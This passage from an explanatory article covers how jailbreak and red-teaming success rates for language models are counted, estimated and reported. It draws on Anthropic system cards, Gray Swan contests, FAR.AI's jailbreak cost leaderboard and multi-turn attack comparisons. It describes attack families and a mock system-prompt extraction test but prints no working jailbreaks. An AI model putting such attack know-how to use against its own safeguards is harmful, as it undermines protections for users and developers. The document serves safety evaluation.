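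VentureBeat presented the same three percentages as coding results, but Anthropic tested coding separately, using Shade, an adaptive automated attacker from Gray Swan. Against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before answering, Shade succeeded 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% with 200. Without extended thinking, the rates were 0.7% and 17.5%. If every attempt had the same, independent chance of success, the rates over 200 attempts would have been roughly 45% and 75%. An attacker that learns from its failures could in principle do better than this formula predicts, but here the differences between scenarios, or the similarity between attempts, evidently lowered the rates more than any learning raised them.

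Anthropic has since retired the Agent Red Teaming benchmark because its newer models scored too well on it. The system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) reports results on a replacement with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Opus 5 failed 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with fifteen, compared with 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the rates at fifteen attempts would have been about 3% for Opus 5 and 38% for Sol. The successes against Sol were therefore much more concentrated than equal chances would produce.

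Anthropic points out that a single attempt against Sol succeeded more often than fifteen attempts against Opus 5. This comparison is sound despite the unequal numbers of attempts, because extra attempts can only raise a success rate and Opus 5 had the lower rate even with more of them. Huang and colleagues' comparison was a problem because the method with the higher score had also had more attempts.

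The card for Opus 5 also reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios with at least one success, which together show how concentrated the successes were. In the coding test, Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. With thinking on, about 45 of the 8,000 attempts (0.56%) succeeded, and they fell in 13 scenarios. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, about 27 scenarios would have had a success. In a test where the model operated a computer through its screen, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. With equal chances, they would have fallen in about nine.

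The two measures can move in opposite directions. Adding a safeguard to Claude Mythos 5 in the coding test lowered the share of successful attempts from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. That rise could easily be due to chance, because ASR@k has only one result per goal. For 13 broken scenarios out of 40, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 20% to 48%, even with 8,000 attempts.

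### Estimating ASR@k from fewer attempts

A tester who has made n attempts at a goal and recorded c successes can estimate the chance of success for any smaller number of attempts, k, by asking how often k attempts drawn at random from the log would include a success. The number of ways to choose k attempts from n is written C(n, k), so the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

For a goal with two successes in 20 attempts, the estimated chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 76%. Putting the observed 10% success rate into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, with k = 10, gives 65%. That shortcut is too low on average because the observed rate is uncertain and the formula is concave in p. Averaging the correct estimates over all goals gives ASR@k. The method requires the tester to keep making fresh attempts after the first success, and it can't be used when k is larger than the number of attempts made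 on a goal (n).

Estimating the success rate for more attempts than were logged requires a model of how the chance of success varies between goals. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume that each goal has its own fixed chance of success per attempt, drawn from a beta distribution. This distribution covers values between 0 and 1, and two parameters, α and β, set its shape. Its mean is α / (α + β). Many goals have a chance close to zero when α is small, and many have a chance close to one when β is small.

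Averaging (1 − p)ᵏ over this distribution gives the share of goals still unbroken after k attempts:

1 − ASR@k = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)

Each factor is the chance that a goal which has survived so far will survive one more attempt. The factors get closer to 1 as k grows, because the easy goals break early and leave the hard ones behind. For large k, the product is approximately a constant times k^(−α). Making ten times as many attempts therefore multiplies the unbroken share by about 10^(−α), so a larger α means faster growth. (One remark in the paper links a small α to rapid growth, which contradicts its own formula.)

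In practice, a tester makes n attempts at each goal, finds the α and β that best explain the numbers of successes, and predicts the rate for a larger number of attempts, N:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 goals, using three attacks, two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, both now old) and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts at every goal in each of the 12 combinations, so they knew the true ASR@1000. They then drew 100 attempts per goal and predicted it. The average error was 1.66 percentage points. (The introduction gives 1.25, which doesn't match the results table.)

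A simpler method, which puts each goal's observed success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, was off by 12.04 points on average. It fails mainly on goals with no successes in the first 100 attempts, because it predicts that they will never succeed. A goal with a 0.2% chance of success per attempt has an 82% chance of no successes in 100 attempts, but an 86% chance of at least one in 1,000.

The experiment also shows that the better attack can depend on the number of attempts, k. Against GPT-4.1-mini, adversarial suffixes from a model trained to write them succeeded more often on the first attempt than random changes to the letters of the request, but by the fifteenth attempt the random changes had the higher success rate. The rates below follow from the parameters that Feng and colleagues fitted for one of the judges.

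| Attack | α | β | ASR@1 | ASR@15 | ASR@100 | ASR@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained suffixes | 0.16 | 0.44 | 27% | 52% | 65% | 76% |
| Random letter changes | 0.37 | 2.14 | 15% | 56% | 77% | 90% |

The measured values of ASR@1000 were 75.2% and 92.6%. For the suffixes, both parameters are well below 1, which means that most goals were either very easy or very hard. The suffixes broke the easy ones almost at once and then made slow progress. The random changes rarely worked on any one try, but they left fewer goals with almost no chance of success. The suffixes rank higher by ASR@1 and the random changes by ASR@100, so a paper that reported only one of these measures would recommend whichever attack it favored.

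The beta distribution passed the researchers' statistical checks in only nine of the 12 combinations, and the largest prediction error, about six points, came from one of the other three. It also implies that every goal will break given enough attempts. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a fraction π of the goals never break, so that ASR@k levels off at 1 − π. An extension like this seems necessary to fit the Opus 4.5 figures. A beta distribution that matches the rates at one and ten attempts predicts about 85% at a hundred, far above the reported 63.0%.

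A fitted curve applies only to one combination of attack, target model, judge and list of goals. When a tester can make only a limited number of attempts, adding goals can be more useful than making more attempts at each one. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, Feng and colleagues got the most precise estimate of α from about ten attempts at each of 1,000 goals.

### Why turns in one conversation are not k attempts

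Feng and colleagues assume that attempts are independent given the goal. This requires a newly generated attack, a new reply and a new verdict from the judge for each attempt.

Turns in one conversation break the assumption of independence, because the model receives its own earlier replies as input. The saved conversation in the earlier example has one refusal followed by nine harmful replies. Counting its turns as ten independent attempts gives a success rate of 90%, which implies that two more attempts would almost certainly reach the goal. But if all 20 conversations in the log pursued that goal and only this one succeeded, a new conversation would succeed about 5% of the time, and at least one of two new conversations would succeed about 10% of the time.

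The error also distorts predictions for a whole list of goals. Suppose each of the 20 conversations had pursued a different goal. The tester would log nine successes in ten attempts for one goal and none for the other 19. Fitted to this log, the beta model would imply that one goal is very easy and many are nearly impossible, and would predict that further attempts add little. But the goals may all be equally difficult, and the nine successes may have occurred together only because they shared a conversation. In that case, fresh conversations would achieve many more of the goals than the model predicts.

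A refusal can affect later attempts in the same conversation. Suppose a model breaks at the first turn in 30% of conversations, but once it has refused, it refuses for the rest of the conversation. Ten turns in one conversation then reach the goal 30% of the time, while ten fresh conversations reach it at least once 97% of the time. A tester who describes either procedure only as "ten attempts" leaves out whether the attempts shared a conversation, which accounts for the whole difference.

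### Turn limits and restarts

A multi-turn study therefore has to report at least two limits, the number of turns allowed in each conversation and the number of times the tester could start again. The total number of messages can't replace them. Suppose that another model never breaks before turn 5, breaks at that turn in 60% of conversations, and never breaks later if it hasn't broken by then. A tester who may send ten messages has several ways to use them:

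| Use of ten messages | Chance of reaching the goal |
|---|---|
| Ten conversations of one turn | 0% |
| One conversation of ten turns | 60% |
| Two conversations of five turns | 84% |

Suppose each conversation has a chance c of reaching the goal within its turn limit, and conversations are independent given the goal. The chance that at least one of r conversations succeeds is then 1 − (1 − c)ʳ. The turn limit affects c, and the number of restarts determines r, but a reader can't work out either value from the final success rate alone. An attack that works in 60% of conversations and gets one try scores about the same as an attack that works in 20% and gets four.

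When a model refuses a message, many automated attacks delete the message and the refusal from the conversation, reword the message and send it again. The final transcript may then show five turns with no refusals, although the attacker sent 15 messages. The deleted attempts no longer affect the model, but each was a chance to succeed, so they should count toward the budget.

In the comparison mentioned earlier, Zhang and colleagues ran five multi-turn attacks under two budgets. Under the generous budget, each attack followed its original design and could use up to 50 exchanges with the target model per goal. Under the restricted budget, each attack had at most ten exchanges and three retries per turn, and couldn't restart after a failure. The table gives the success rates against GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025.

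| Attack | Generous budget | Restricted budget | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 81.1% | 45.9% | −35.2 |
| FITD | 71.1% | 65.4% | −5.7 |
| XTeaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | −24.8 |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | −20.1 |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | +0.8 |

CoA led under the generous budget but fell well behind FITD under the restricted one. The three attacks that lost the most rely on going back or starting again. CoA can repeatedly return to an earlier point in the conversation, XTeaming can restart with a new strategy, and ActorBreaker can switch to a different cast of characters. Crescendo, which follows a single strategy, lost almost nothing and moved from last place to fourth.

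Comparisons within a row are fairer than comparisons within a column, because the attacks used their own judges and some judges were more lenient than others. The restricted setting also changed several limits at once, so we can't tell how much of CoA's loss came from the ban on restarts and how much from the lower cap on exchanges. Giving every attack the same budget still favors some of them, since a ten-exchange limit suits attacks designed for short conversations and a generous allowance of restarts suits attacks designed to use them. Reporting the success rate at several budgets would let readers compare the attacks at the budget that matches the attacker they are worried about.

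## What can be concluded when the number of trials is unknown

Readers can relate a success rate to the number of attempts an attacker can make only if the tester counted the trials. Often the only evidence is a handful of harmful replies with no record of how many tries they took, so three replies could have come from three conversations or three thousand.

### How failures drop out of the record

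Failed attempts mostly go missing from the record for ordinary reasons. Testers take screenshots of harmful replies but rarely save repeated refusals, and those who tidy up their chat history tend to delete the unsuccessful conversations. Bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, receive reports of jailbreaks that work but not of the chats in which the model behaved well. The rules of Gray Swan's *def con 33*, a 2025 contest, allowed unlimited attempts and offered prizes for the breaks that participants submitted, so the entries were all successes by design.

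Saving some of the failures doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a tester saves a share *a* of the successes and a share *b* of the failures. The odds of success among the saved conversations are then

saved odds = true odds × (a / b)

If 5% of conversations succeed, the true odds of success are 1 to 19. If a tester saves every success and one failure in ten, the odds among the saved conversations are 10 to 19, so 34% of them are successes. If the tester saves no failures, the saved success rate is 100% whatever the true rate. The formula can also recover the true rate from the saved rate, but only if *a* and *b* are known, and testers who save selectively rarely record them.

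Selection also occurs when people share their results. Suppose 10,000 people each try a jailbreak once and it works one time in 10,000. There is a 63% chance that at least one of them succeeds. Someone who succeeds and posts a screenshot can truthfully report one success in one try. The relevant number of trials is still 10,000, because anyone else who succeeded would have posted too, but in practice nobody knows that number.

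Successes can also go unreported. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that researchers who discover jailbreaks have no safe and reliable way to tell the developers. A developer that counts incoming reports may therefore be missing some successes as well as the total number of trials.

### What a count of successes supports

A collection of successes proves that the failure can happen, and it shows which goals the tester reached and how harmful the replies were. Without the number of trials, the failure rate could still be almost anything above zero.

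| Conversations behind one success | Success rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2.5% to 100% |
| 20 | 5% | 0.1% to 25% |
| 500 | 0.2% | 0.005% to 1.1% |

Without the number of trials, a reader can't even tell whether one success should raise or lower their estimate of the risk. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that a model responds harmfully to 1% of prompts or to only 0.5%. By Kaur's formula, exactly one harmful reply among n independent prompts multiplies the odds of the 1% hypothesis by

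2 × (0.99 / 0.995)ⁿ⁻¹

How much one harmful reply changes the odds that a model's rate of harmful replies is 1% rather than 0.5% depends on how many prompts the tester sent. If the tester sent one prompt, the odds double. If the tester sent about 139, they stay the same. If the tester sent 520, the size of a widely used test set, they fall to about a seventh of what they were, because a model with a 1% rate would have given around five harmful replies instead of one.

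Even a rough range for the number of trials helps to bound the success rate. Suppose a tester has three successes and remembers between 50 and 200 conversations. The observed rate is then between 1.5% and 6%. To allow for chance as well, we can take the lower end of the exact interval for 3 out of 200 and the upper end for 3 out of 50, which gives 0.3% to 17%. That range is wide, but it rules out the claim that the attack usually works. If the tester remembers only "at least 50", the observed rate is at most 6% and has no useful lower limit.

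Practical limits can put an upper bound on the number of trials. Someone who tested by hand for one eight-hour day, in conversations that took at least five minutes each, can't have held more than 96 conversations. A single break is therefore at least 1% of that day's conversations. Invoices and message quotas can also provide an upper bound. But the unit has to be clear, because "about 100 attempts" might mean 100 conversations or 100 messages in ten conversations.

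When a report gives a rounded percentage but no counts, readers can sometimes work out a minimum number of trials. A rate of 0.2% implies at least 400 trials, because one success in fewer trials would round to 0.3% or more. This works only for low rates, since 50% could be one success in two trials. A rate of 0% could come from any number of trials, so it puts no upper limit on the true rate.

### Stopping at the first success

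A tester who stops at the first success may report a misleading rate even if the count is accurate. Suppose attacks succeed in 5% of new conversations, and many testers each open new conversations until one succeeds. If each tester reports one success divided by the number of conversations opened, the reported rates average about 16%, more than three times the true rate.

The lucky testers cause most of the error. One in 20 succeeds on the first try and reports 100%, which alone adds five percentage points to the average. Another 4.75% succeed on the second try and report 50%, adding 2.4 points. An unlucky tester who needs 60 tries reports 1.7%, which is only 3.3 points below the truth and can't offset a report that is 95 points above it. If p is the true rate, the average report is

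p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p)

which is 15.8% for p = 5%. The median is better but still too high, at one success in 14 tries, or 7%.

Adding up the counts before dividing removes most of this bias, provided everyone's counts are included. A thousand such testers would have 1,000 successes in about 20,000 conversations, which gives the correct 5%. Suppose instead that the testers give up after 20 failures. About 642 of the 1,000 succeed, after 8.8 tries on average. If only they report, their 642 successes in about 5,660 conversations give a rate of 11.3%. Including the other 7,170 conversations, held by the 358 testers who gave up, brings the rate back to 5%.

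A single tester can avoid the bias by deciding in advance to stop at the k-th success, where k is at least 2. If that success comes on try n, the estimate is

(k − 1) / (n − 1)

If a tester stops at the third success, on the 41st conversation, the formula gives 2 out of 40, or 5%, while the simple fraction of 3 out of 41 gives 7.3%. The formula leaves out the last conversation because the tester stops only after a success, so that conversation had to be a success whatever the true rate.

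The estimate, (k − 1)/(n − 1), is right on average. The probability of stopping on try n is C(n − 1, k − 1) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Multiplying this by the estimate turns C(n − 1, k − 1) into C(n − 2, k − 2), so the product is p times the probability that the (k − 1)-th success comes on try n − 1. Those probabilities add up to 1 over all n, so the average estimate is p.

With k = 1, the formula gives zero for every tester who fails at least once and 0/0 for a tester who succeeds immediately, so one success is too little information for a usable unbiased estimate. Two successes are enough for the formula to work but not for a precise answer, since a tester whose first two conversations both succeed will get 100%. In every case, the tester must have logged the failures, because n includes every unsuccessful conversation and three screenshots of successes show only that k is 3.

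The reason for stopping also affects the error margin. The interval of 0.1% to 25% for one break in 20 conversations assumes that the tester planned to hold 20. If the tester instead stopped at the 20th conversation because it was the first to break, the interval is 0.1% to 18%, since a higher rate would probably have ended the test sooner.

When goals differ in difficulty, a pooled success rate can mostly reflect the hard ones, because testers who leave each goal as soon as they reach it spend most of their tries on the hard goals. For example, if one goal has a 50% chance of success per conversation and another has a 1% chance, reaching both takes about 102 conversations on average. Two successes in 102 conversations give a pooled rate of about 2%, while the average of the two chances is 25.5%. Both figures are correct, but the pooled rate gives the hard goal far more weight.

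### Breaks, messages and people in the Gray Swan Arena

Public competitions can keep better records than individual testers, because the platform can log every message whether or not the attack works. Gray Swan runs such competitions in its Arena, where people try to break anonymised models for prizes. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's safety tests, gives figures for a challenge held from November 16 to 27, 2026, with 4,508 participants and 26 models. Participants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 157,308 (2.8%) were breaks. At least one break was recorded by 1,179 participants (26%).

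Gray Swan defines an attempt here as a user message, so the 2.8% is a rate per message, pooled over participants, models and goals. The rate for individual models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. It depends on the participants' style of attack as well as on the model, because someone who builds up to a request over ten messages and succeeds with the last has a rate of 10%, while someone who gets the same reply with one message has a rate of 100%.

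In the 26% figure, each person is one trial. The figure is the share of participants who broke at least one model, so it depends on who entered and how hard they tried. A participant who broke one model once counts the same as someone who broke all of them hundreds of times, and a participant who left after three messages counts as a failure just like someone who tried for twelve days without success.

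Breaks were very unevenly distributed among participants. If each message had the same independent 2.8% chance of a break, 11 messages would give a participant a 26% chance of at least one. The average participant sent about 1,260. At that number almost everyone would have had a break, but 74% had none and the rest averaged 133 each. A small group may have sent most of the messages, been far more skilled, or had many breaks in the same conversations.

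The last possibility matters most for interpreting the total of 157,308. The tracker's home page gives this total without stating whether a second harmful reply in the same conversation counts as another break. The rule can't be inferred from Gray Swan's other events, because their scoring has differed. Participants in Gray Swan's *Proving Ground*, a practice arena, earned ten points for every successful break. In a spring 2025 challenge with the UK AI Security Institute, Gray Swan (2025) ranked participants by unique breaks. Five people tied for first place with 924, which is 21 models times 44 target behaviours, so they had probably broken every combination.

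The rule on repeats could greatly change the rate per conversation. If the November conversations averaged three messages, there were 1.9 million of them. In that case, 8.3% of conversations broke if each broken conversation contained one break, but only 0.9% did if each contained nine, as in the earlier example. The actual share could lie outside this range because the three-message average is an assumption. Calculating it would require two more totals, the number of conversations and the number with at least one break.

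The choice of unit also makes the two challenges hard to compare. For the 2025 event, Gray Swan reported 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 breaks, and calculated each model's success rate by dividing breaks by chats. The chats listed for the 22 models add up to 1.8 million, so an attempt in that event was a whole chat. The overall rate was about 3.5% per chat, compared with 2.8% per message in November 2026. Overlooking the change of unit could make models seem slightly harder to break in 2026. With three messages and at most one break per chat, the 2026 rate would be 8.3% per chat, more than twice the 2025 rate. The models and goals also changed, so even rates in the same unit wouldn't isolate a change in safety.

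A single event can also produce very different headline figures. Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the Arena, cites both a 100% attack success rate and one policy violation in every 25 chats, or 4%. The two are compatible if the 100% counts the targets that someone eventually broke and the 4% counts individual chats. Heard alone, the first figure gives a much worse impression of the models than the second.

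### Missing counts in developers' own reports

Developers have complete logs of their own tests, so their reports needn't have these gaps. Kaur searched nine public documents on leading models, covering versions of GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama, for results that give the share of trials in which a model did something harmful. Only one result gave both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. None included the information about dependence that a reader needs to calculate an error margin, such as the correlation between replies to the same prompt.

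Kaur doesn't identify the one result, but it could be Claude 2's four flagged prompts out of 328. If so, even the best-documented figure in the set doesn't include the number of harmful replies.

Kaur calls the review preliminary and plans to publish the full audit separately. The newest of the nine documents dates from May 2025, so the review is weak evidence about current practice. At least one later document, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, is more complete. It gives the number of scenarios, the attempts per scenario and the success rate to two decimal places, so readers can calculate the 45 successes in 8,000 coding attempts mentioned earlier. The reported rate of 0.56% alone would also be consistent with one success in 180 attempts.

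### Counting effort instead of trials

Another option when the number of trials is uncertain is to measure how many hours or how much money a success takes. Effort is also informative when every model eventually breaks. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that testers have jailbroken every leading model, but that better safeguards have made the work much harder. A success rate of 100% for every model would hide that change. Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that in the first Arena contest, in 2024, some open models broke within minutes, while models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours but usually broke within about a day.

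FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, has turned this idea into a price. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four models in the summer of 2026 on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They combined 67 known jailbreaking techniques into 1,500 variants. A program chose 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together the other 500. A variant counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 goals in one of the five domains.

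| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random variants | In 500 expert variants | Average cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The average cost of a universal jailbreak is the total spending on a model divided by the number found. The spending includes every variant that failed, so the average accounts for failures that a folder of screenshots would leave out. Requiring a jailbreak to work on 75% of goals also excludes lucky single replies.

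The average still has a counting problem. It credits all 63 successes against Grok, even if many are small variations on one idea, and it assumes that an attacker benefits from all of them. A real attacker may need only one. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost for an attacker who tries variants in random order and stops at the first universal jailbreak:

cost = price per test × tests per variant × variants per success × redundancy factor

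The attacker first tries each variant on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. Any variant that passes is tried on 95 more, for a total of 103, which is enough to distinguish a variant that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. If a share s of variants pass the first check, the average number of requests per variant is 8 + 95s. The redundancy factor is 1 when the successful variants use entirely different techniques and rises as their techniques overlap. Ten equally reliable variants built from identical techniques would have a factor of 10, so they would count as one discovery, much as nine harmful replies in one conversation count as one break.

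This correction can change an estimate considerably. In its launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI gives a cost of $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, the lowest of any domain. For an attacker who stops at the first success, the estimate is $206, the highest of the four domains where Grok 4.5 was jailbroken. FAR.AI also claims in the announcement that $58 was enough for an attack that worked across every domain. The technical report doesn't support this, because $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that works in at least one domain, and none of the 1,500 variants was universal for Grok 4.5 in biology.

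The price also depends on how the attacker searches. If the attacker skips the eight-request check and runs the full test on every variant, the estimated price for Gemini in the cyber domain rises from $581 to about $6,200. The order of the models stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied this and other assumptions. Grok was the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini, and Fable 5 and Sol both cost more than either. The ranking is therefore better supported than any of the dollar amounts.

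Skill makes an even larger difference. Against Grok, 77% of the expert's variants were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%, about a 26-fold difference with the same set of techniques. All 500 expert variants came from one person, so the test doesn't measure how much experts differ from one another. The price also covers only the use of the model, not the expert's time or the cost of building the software. Timm and colleagues describe it as a relative measure of difficulty for attackers who don't have their tools. Even as a relative measure, it depends on pricing as well as security, since a developer that halved its charges would halve the cost of breaking its model without changing any safeguard.

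For models with no successes, Timm and colleagues can give only a lower limit on the cost, which is $14,200 in each domain. They derive this limit from the rule of three, which implies that if none of V variants works, an attacker would need to try at least V/3 variants on average. The limit therefore depends on the size of FAR.AI's search as well as the strength of the safeguards, and would double if the researchers tested twice as many variants and again had no successes.

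The $14,200 is also an average. If each variant has the same small chance of working, half of all attackers find a working one after spending less than 70% of the average, or about $9,900 if the true average were exactly $14,200. The limit applies only to combinations of these 67 techniques. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. These attacks cost more to run but can be especially effective against well-defended models.

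Even when testers measure effort, readers need to know how many campaigns took place. Suppose ten teams attack a model independently, and each would need to spend $1,000 on average to break it. The fastest team will succeed after spending about $100 on average. If only that team publishes, readers will think the model costs $100 to break, although the ten teams together have spent about $1,000 by then. FAR.AI's random search avoids this problem because its costs cover the whole set of variants. To interpret an individual tester's claim to have broken a model in an hour, readers also need to know how many earlier sessions failed and how many other people tried.

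## What to record so that others can reproduce a finding

Testers can prevent most of these problems by recording every attempt during the test, since reconstructing the record later rarely works. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the logged data weren't detailed enough to reanalyse.

A good record lets another person repeat the test and check the count. A saved prompt and model name help a little with repeating the test, but not with checking the count.

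### Fields for repeating the test

The configuration is everything that determines how the tested system runs, including the model version, system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), sampling settings, tools, memory and filters. Without a record of it, readers may blame the model for something that a setting caused. Kaur argues that a harm rate always depends on the attack method, the scoring rule, the threat model (the assumptions about the attacker) and the sampling procedure, as well as on the model.

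In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) give most of the details needed to repeat their tests. They used version 0.13.2 of Garak, an open-source program that sends known attacks to a model and scores the replies. They set the temperature to zero, limited replies to 512 tokens (words or parts of words), and ran each test with three seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices. Recording a seed doesn't guarantee identical replies, because the developer's servers also add variation. The length limit matters too, because a low one can cut a reply off before the harmful part. Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier work in which success rates fell as replies got longer, possibly because the judge's error rate changed with length.

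The tester should save the variant, which is the exact wording of the test input, character for character. A summary such as "a role-play prompt" isn't enough, because a model may refuse one wording and answer another. The tester should also link the variant to its base request, so that readers can compare the model's behaviour with and without the attack. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs public AI tests, calls the difference between the two the "Resilience Gap". Labels for types of attack also need fixed definitions. A classification of single-message attacks from MLCommons (2026) assigns each attack to exactly one category, so that two testers don't file the same variant under different names.

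The expected result is a note, written before the first run, of what the model should do and which replies will count as successes. It prevents the tester from choosing the definition of success after reading the replies. Suppose a harmless reply has an independent 1% chance of resembling each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. A tester who accepts any of the 20 will find a "success" in about 18% of harmless replies, compared with 1% for a tester who named one kind in advance. Kaur recommends publicly registering the harm categories, sampling strategy and decision criteria before anyone decides whether to release the model.

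The observed result should include the full transcript and the judge's verdict on every reply, including refusals. An excerpt can hide that the user supplied the harmful content earlier and the model only repeated it. The entry should also show what stopped each failed attempt. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduces a safety index that separates requests the developer's interface blocked from those the model itself refused. Suppose a filter blocks ten of 20 conversations and the attack succeeds in one of the other ten. The attack's success rate is then 5% against the product, but 10% in the conversations the model handled.

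### Fields for checking the count

Six more fields show what the successes and failures are counts of.

| Field | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Conversation identifier | Counting nine replies from one conversation as nine breaks |
| Turn number | Mistaking a continuation for the first success |
| Parent branch | Counting a copy of a half-finished conversation as a fresh one |
| Attempt number | Leaving out earlier tries at the same goal |
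| Stopping rule | Treating a test that ended at its first success as one of planned length |
| Failed and abandoned attempts | Reporting successes without a denominator |

The record of an abandoned conversation should include the last completed turn and why the conversation ended. A dropped connection usually has nothing to do with the model's behaviour, so the tester can repeat the run if the rules set beforehand allow it. But if the tester gave up because the model seemed unlikely to comply, replacing the conversation with a new run discards one that would probably have failed.

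### A completed record for the broken conversation

In the earlier example, a tester held 20 conversations of ten turns each, and one broke at turn 2. Suppose that all 20 pursued the same goal with the same ten prewritten messages, and that the seventh conversation was the one that broke. The table shows the record of that conversation, with a soup recipe in place of anything harmful.

| Field | Entry |
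|---|---|
| Goal | Get the model to reveal a soup recipe that its system prompt tells it to keep secret |
| Configuration | Example Model 4.1 through the developer's programming interface; system prompt S3; temperature 1.0; limit of 1,000 tokens per reply; no tools or memory; standard filters |
| Date and time | 2 December 2026, 14:05 to 14:31 UTC |
| Variant | V2, ten fixed messages, saved in full |
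| Expected result (written 1 December) | The model refuses at every turn. A reply that names any secret ingredient counts as a success |
| Conversation identifier | C07 |
| Parent branch | None |
| Attempt number | 7 |
| Stopping rule | 20 conversations of ten turns each, whatever happens |
| Observed result | Refusal by the model at turn 1; ingredients named at turns 2 to 10 |
| Judge | Example Judge 2.0 with instructions J1; one person also checked all ten replies and agreed |
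| Transcript | File C07, 20 messages, unedited |

The tester fills in the same fields for the other 19 conversations. The verdicts for the whole test then fit in four lines.

| Conversation | Parent branch | Turns | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| C01 to C06 | None | 1 to 10 | Failure at every turn |
| C07 | None | 1 | Failure |
| C07 | None | 2 to 10 | Success at every turn |
| C08 to C20 | None | 1 to 10 | Failure at every turn |

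There are 20 identifiers and none has a parent, so the tester held 20 fresh conversations. Successes appear under only one identifier, C07, so the rate is 1 out of 20, or 5%. The first success in C07 is at turn 2, so that turn is the break and turns 3 to 10 are eight continuations. A reader can also calculate the share of harmful turns from the same lines (9 out of 200). Because the stopping rule fixed the number of conversations in advance, the exact interval of 0.1% to 25% applies.

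Suppose the tester later returns to C07 and makes three branches after turn 2, recorded as C21, C22 and C23, and the model complies in all three. Without the parent field, these would look like three new conversations that broke, and the rate would rise to 4 out of 23, or 17%. With "C07, turn 2" entered as their parent, a reader can see that they continue the same break and that the rate is still 1 out of 20.

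### Why the date and version matter

A developer can change a model hosted on its own servers without the tester noticing. Even when the model stays the same, the filters around it may change. Anthropic uses separate AI systems called classifiers to block dangerous cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5. It set them to block more borderline requests than it did for earlier models, and it warns that they "might change over time" in response to feedback. A jailbreak that works in June may therefore fail in July, even if the model's name and version are the same.

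New versions also appear quickly. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, as separate targets. A log that gives only "Claude Fable" could mean either version or the later Fable 5.2. Davies reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, so an undated success may have been against safeguards that no longer exist. Artificial Analysis labels the results in its article as launch results and links to a separate page with current ones.

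The date can also affect how serious a finding is. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. At that time, such a model would have given attackers something no other tool could. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same output gives them nothing new and scores zero for capability gain on Anthropic's proposed severity scale.

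Where the developer offers a fixed, dated version of a model, testers should use it and save the version name returned with each reply. They can also send a set of control requests at the start and end of the test to check whether the system changed in between. Requests that the model refuses about half the time work best, because they make a small change in the safeguards easiest to see. With 100 such requests each time, chance alone would rarely move the refusal rate by more than about 14 percentage points, so a larger change suggests that the system changed.

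Showing that an update made a model safer takes many more trials. Kaur calculates that a one-sided test needs about 3,700 independent prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. By the same method, detecting a fall from 5% to 2.5% takes about 710 conversations per version. If a jailbreak worked in one of 20 conversations before an update and none of 20 after it, the developer has almost no evidence that the update helped.

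### Why the record must name the judge

Erez and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge matters. They ran Garak's 25 categories of attack on three models and scored about 23,000 replies twice, first with Garak's default judges, most of which look for fixed words or patterns, and then with Grok 4.1, a language model. The two sets of verdicts differed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. In the "Misleading" category, they differed on 97%. At that level of disagreement, a success rate of 90% according to one judge would be roughly 10% according to the other.

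The researchers used another model, GPT-5.2, as a reference to find out which verdicts were better. In the 22 unstable categories, the default judges agreed with GPT-5.2 on 72% of replies, while Grok agreed with it on 89%. The default judges were still more accurate in four categories, so a language model isn't always the better choice. GPT-5.2 itself agreed with the paper's first author on 93% of 200 replies, and its errors were mostly false alarms.

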